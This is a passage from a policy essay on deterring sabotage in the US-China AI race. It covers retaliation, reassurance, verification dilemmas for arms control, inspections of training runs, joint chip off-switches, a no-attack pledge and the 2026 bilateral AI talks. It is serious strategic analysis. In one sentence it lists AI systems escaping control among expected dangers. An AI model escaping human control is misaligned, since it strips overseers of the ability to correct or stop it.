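On balance, RAND makes the better case for ordinary resilience, such as backups, spare capacity and good cybersecurity. These measures are spread over years, give a rival no obvious deadline for attacking, and also protect against thieves and terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues are more persuasive in opposing a sudden move of the most advanced project into a bunker, where nobody outside could tell what it was doing.

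### Threatening to retaliate

Threatening retaliation may cost less than protecting against sabotage, since the United States already pays for armed forces that could fight China. The difficulty is making the threat believable and severe enough. Mueller points out that a country losing the race might happily accept sabotage of its own AI in exchange for sabotaging its rival's, so the defender would have to threaten something outside the AI industry. But a rival may doubt that anyone would start a wider conflict over a failed training run.

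Large attacks are the easiest to deter. Crippling American AI with missiles would take many strikes, and no government could be confident that the United States, a nuclear power, would tolerate them. Nuclear retaliation stops being a plausible response below some level of damage, but that level is unknown.

A government can make smaller threats more credible by publicly committing to carry them out, so that its leaders would be embarrassed if they did nothing. It can also place data centres near towns, so that an attack on a data centre is more likely to escalate. However, the remote sites that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend seem preferable, because sites near towns would endanger civilians to deter missile strikes, already the least likely kind of attack, and would not deter hackers.

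The threat of retaliation does little to prevent secret attacks, so Mueller considers better methods of tracing them clearly worthwhile. These methods would also help protect an innocent rival from being blamed for a software fault. A drawback of preparing to retaliate is that the same weapons can be used to attack first.

### Reassuring the rival

A government considering an attack compares it with what it expects to happen if it does nothing. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 largely because its leaders thought their position would only get worse, and Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in AI might reason the same way.

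Reassurance could include joint research, exchanges of technology or more openness about a project's purpose. Even a group of countries that excluded China might reassure Beijing, if Beijing expected American allies to have a moderating influence. Mueller cautions that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments weigh actions more heavily than words. A country that races as hard as it can will struggle to appear harmless. Rewards work best when they continue only while both sides behave well, because a single large concession gives the recipient no reason to keep its side of the bargain.

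Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AGI will bring. This would require almost no resources, but companies that want to attract investors influence expectations more than governments do. The Trump administration has done the opposite by calling all AI "super intelligence".

Mazarr's proposal combines reassurance with protection. He calls it Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four parts:

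- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and show restraint in how they use new AI capabilities.
- Each improves its intelligence about the other's progress, and about accidents and misuse.
- The United States keeps investing so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- Society becomes more resilient, through better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, disaster recovery and practice at working with damaged systems.

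Mazarr considers the last part the most important. He doubts that any single advance would let one country dominate the others, because discoveries need testing and factories take time to build. He expects the main dangers to be a series of separate threats, such as terrorists with AI-designed pathogens or AI systems that escape control. Bombing a rival's data centres would not help with most of these.

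The proposal is less provocative than MAIM and asks governments to do several things that would be useful anyway. It has two weaknesses. Hiding and dispersing data centres, which Mazarr recommends, makes it harder for the other side to see that a project is harmless. And if AI progress suddenly sped up, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust to rely on promises alone, and hopes that resilience would limit the damage if they failed. That hope is reasonable if one side leads by a few months, but not if its lead could let it disarm a rival.

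### Why arms control is difficult

An agreement that rivals can verify would reassure them more than a promise. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states so seldom reach such agreements despite spending so much on arming against each other. They argue that inspections must reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its word, but not so much that they help the other side attack it, and that for many weapons no level of inspection meets both conditions.

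In an invented example, a country gains 30 if it cheats without being caught and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. Let m be the chance that they catch it, which rises as inspections become more thorough. The country expects no net gain from cheating if m is at least 30/(30 + 20), or 0.6.

Inspectors also learn where a site's weak points are, which makes sabotage easier. Suppose the other side's chance of successful sabotage is 0.2 + 0.5m, where m is the level of inspection, and that it will attack if this chance rises above 0.4. Inspections are then safe only if m is no higher than 0.4, so no agreement is possible if it needs an m of at least 0.6. If better methods revealed half as much about the site, the chance would be 0.2 + 0.25m, and any m between 0.6 and 0.8 would work.

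In one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, UN inspectors had to examine Iraq's weapons programmes in the 1990s, but the same access could help the United States target Saddam Hussein's regime. In January 1999, American officials told reporters that their intelligence services had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security forces. Inspecting a data centre creates the same problem, since an inspector who knows the layout of its cooling and power systems also knows how to shut it down.

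In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. They consider how easily a technology's military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones, and how widely it is used across the economy and the armed forces.

| | Confined to a few places | Mixed in almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Inspection is simple | Light inspection is enough, as with ships and aircraft |
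| Military use is hard to recognise | Close inspection is needed but bearable, as with nuclear plants | Dead zone: close inspection is needed but would expose too much, as with AI |

Vaynman and Volpe reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because inspectors who examined the algorithms and data of a large AI model might learn both commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Inspectors at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learn little about the host's tanks or submarines.

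Their argument is strong for finished models, which run on ordinary computers and can be put to almost any use. It is weaker for the hardware used to train frontier models. Advanced chips come from very few factories, which is the kind of specialised manufacturing chokepoint they say AI lacks, and the largest data centres are easy to see. An agreement limited to these chips and data centres might stay outside the dead zone.

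### An "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe want leading countries and companies to make military AI easier to recognise, rather than control AI itself. They cite rockets as a precedent. American and Soviet long-range missiles and space launchers looked much alike at first, but by the 1970s outsiders could tell them apart. The missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the launchers stood above ground and burned liquid fuel. These differences arose mainly because the two uses had different needs.

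Members of the proposed cartel would agree to mark military AI with a digital watermark, run it on special chips, develop it on separate networks, and require it to explain its decisions. Auditors would check that members followed these rules. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy military AI from its members, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports.

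Companies might join for commercial reasons. Vaynman and Volpe note that American chemical firms stood to lose about $600 million a year if they were shut out of the markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments also buy a lot of AI, and can offer help with enforcement that companies could not provide for themselves.

A government could cheat on the cartel's rules by leaving the watermark off a military system, so a missing watermark would not show that a system is civilian. The rules would also apply mainly to AI in weapons, whereas a rival that fears superintelligence is worried about the general model in a company's data centre, which might carry no military mark.

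Vaynman and Volpe say their proposal could work only if the first country to reach AGI does not gain a massive advantage from it, nobody can keep a lead secret for long, and the rules do not expose companies' private information. They also assume that commercial developers will generally make their breakthroughs public. If governments believed all this, they would have little reason for a preventive attack anyway. The cartel could help keep a fairly calm rivalry from escalating, but it would probably fail in the situation that worries supporters of MAIM.

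### Checking large training runs

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors might check large training runs without taking a copy of the model. Each chip would occasionally record the model weights held in its memory, and the developer would keep a log of the training run. Inspectors would later repeat small parts of the run on computers that both sides trusted, to see whether the log matched the chips' records. Digital fingerprints of the weights would show a match without revealing the weights.

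Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a secret run used 1 percent of a country's declared chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip used in the run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The sample would not have to grow with the total number of chips, so the method could work for very large data centres.

Inspectors can check only the chips they know about, so someone would also have to track new ones from the factory. Satellites could help find large sites, because a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a useful precedent, because each side promised not to interfere with the satellites and other equipment that the other used to check compliance.

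The larger gap in checking training runs is that dangerous progress may not need a large one. In an intelligence recursion, thousands of AIs running on existing models could do research, and from outside this could look much like a busy commercial service. Checking training runs could slow a race and reduce false alarms, but it could not prove that a recursion had not begun.

### Joint off-switches

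Hendrycks and colleagues recommend joint off-switches. In one possible design, each advanced chip would stop working unless both governments regularly renewed its permission to run. Representative Foster's planned licence bill would work similarly, except that only the US government could grant permission.

The main choice in designing a switch that stops both countries' AI chips is who can use it. If both governments have to agree, the country with the dangerous project can refuse, and its rival still has a reason to sabotage the project. If either government can use the switch alone, the one that feels threatened has an alternative to attacking. The country that is behind would have little reason to use the switch merely to gain an advantage, because a pause would leave it as far behind as before.

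That balance would fail if a country had a secret supply of chips, because it could stop everyone else and keep working. Older chips without the switch would cause the same problem, as would a hacker who stole one government's key. A pause would also cut off services to hospitals, banks and other users unless their chips were exempt, and a country could hide a project on the exempt chips.

Limiting how long and how often each side could call a pause would reduce the harm from misuse. But each government would need a good count of the other's chips before it could trust the pause switch, so the switch belongs late in a programme of cooperation.

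### A pledge not to attack data centres

India and Pakistan have a much simpler agreement. In the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would copy Israel's raid on Osirak and bomb the enrichment plant at Kahuta. On 31 December 1988 the two countries agreed not to damage each other's nuclear facilities, directly or indirectly, or encourage anyone else to do so. Every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites and their coordinates.

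The exchanges continued after the Kargil war of 1999. When the two countries fired missiles at each other's bases in May 2025, India denied rumours that it had hit a nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the pledge works, because both countries had other reasons to avoid nuclear sites, including radioactive fallout and fear of nuclear war. The agreement also has no inspections, and each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

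A similar American-Chinese pledge could name the largest AI data centres, the power plants that serve them and perhaps chip factories. No one would have to inspect models or count chips, so the pledge would avoid the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Publishing the locations of very large sites would reveal little that satellite images don't already show.

The two governments would have to settle some difficult points. A data centre that runs military AI can be a lawful target during a war, so the pledge might cover only peacetime. It would have to mention cyberattacks and corrupted training data explicitly, since the word "damage" might not cover them. Third countries would need to join for it to protect American-owned sites in places such as the Gulf. The governments would also be giving up the threat that MAIM depends on, unless the pledge allowed an exception for a project that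 crossed an agreed red line. Each government would then be tempted to decide for itself that the exception applied.

A pledge not to attack rival AI systems could reduce the chance of an attack, because a government that struck openly would break a specific promise and lose support abroad. It would do less to prevent secret sabotage, which is easy to deny, and it would not hold back a government that thought its survival was at stake. A pledge would still be a sensible early step because it needs few resources and no new technology.

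### The US-China talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons (Volny, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). A new series of talks began after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials think the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument might make the talks easier to defend in Washington, but it also gives China a reason to say less in them.

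The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts that session with Trump's public rejection of limits on AI. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

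On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody has said publicly who will staff the incident channel or what will happen after an alert.

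Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but no written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, reporting that Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

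Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin. The two governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

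None of these announcements mentions sabotage, attacks on data centres or a promise to refrain from them. One reason may be that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who are leading the talks, are responsible for economic policy, while armed forces and intelligence services would carry out any sabotage. Human control of military AI would not prevent sabotage, since a human can order it.

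The incident channel is the most relevant result so far. If a major training run failed and engineers suspected China, American officials could use the channel to ask about it before they retaliated. China would deny involvement if it were guilty, but could offer evidence if it were innocent. Either country could also warn the other about a dangerous fault that might otherwise look like an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable arrangement in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That agreement named the events that required a warning. The AI channel will need a similar list, which should include suspected sabotage of a data centre.
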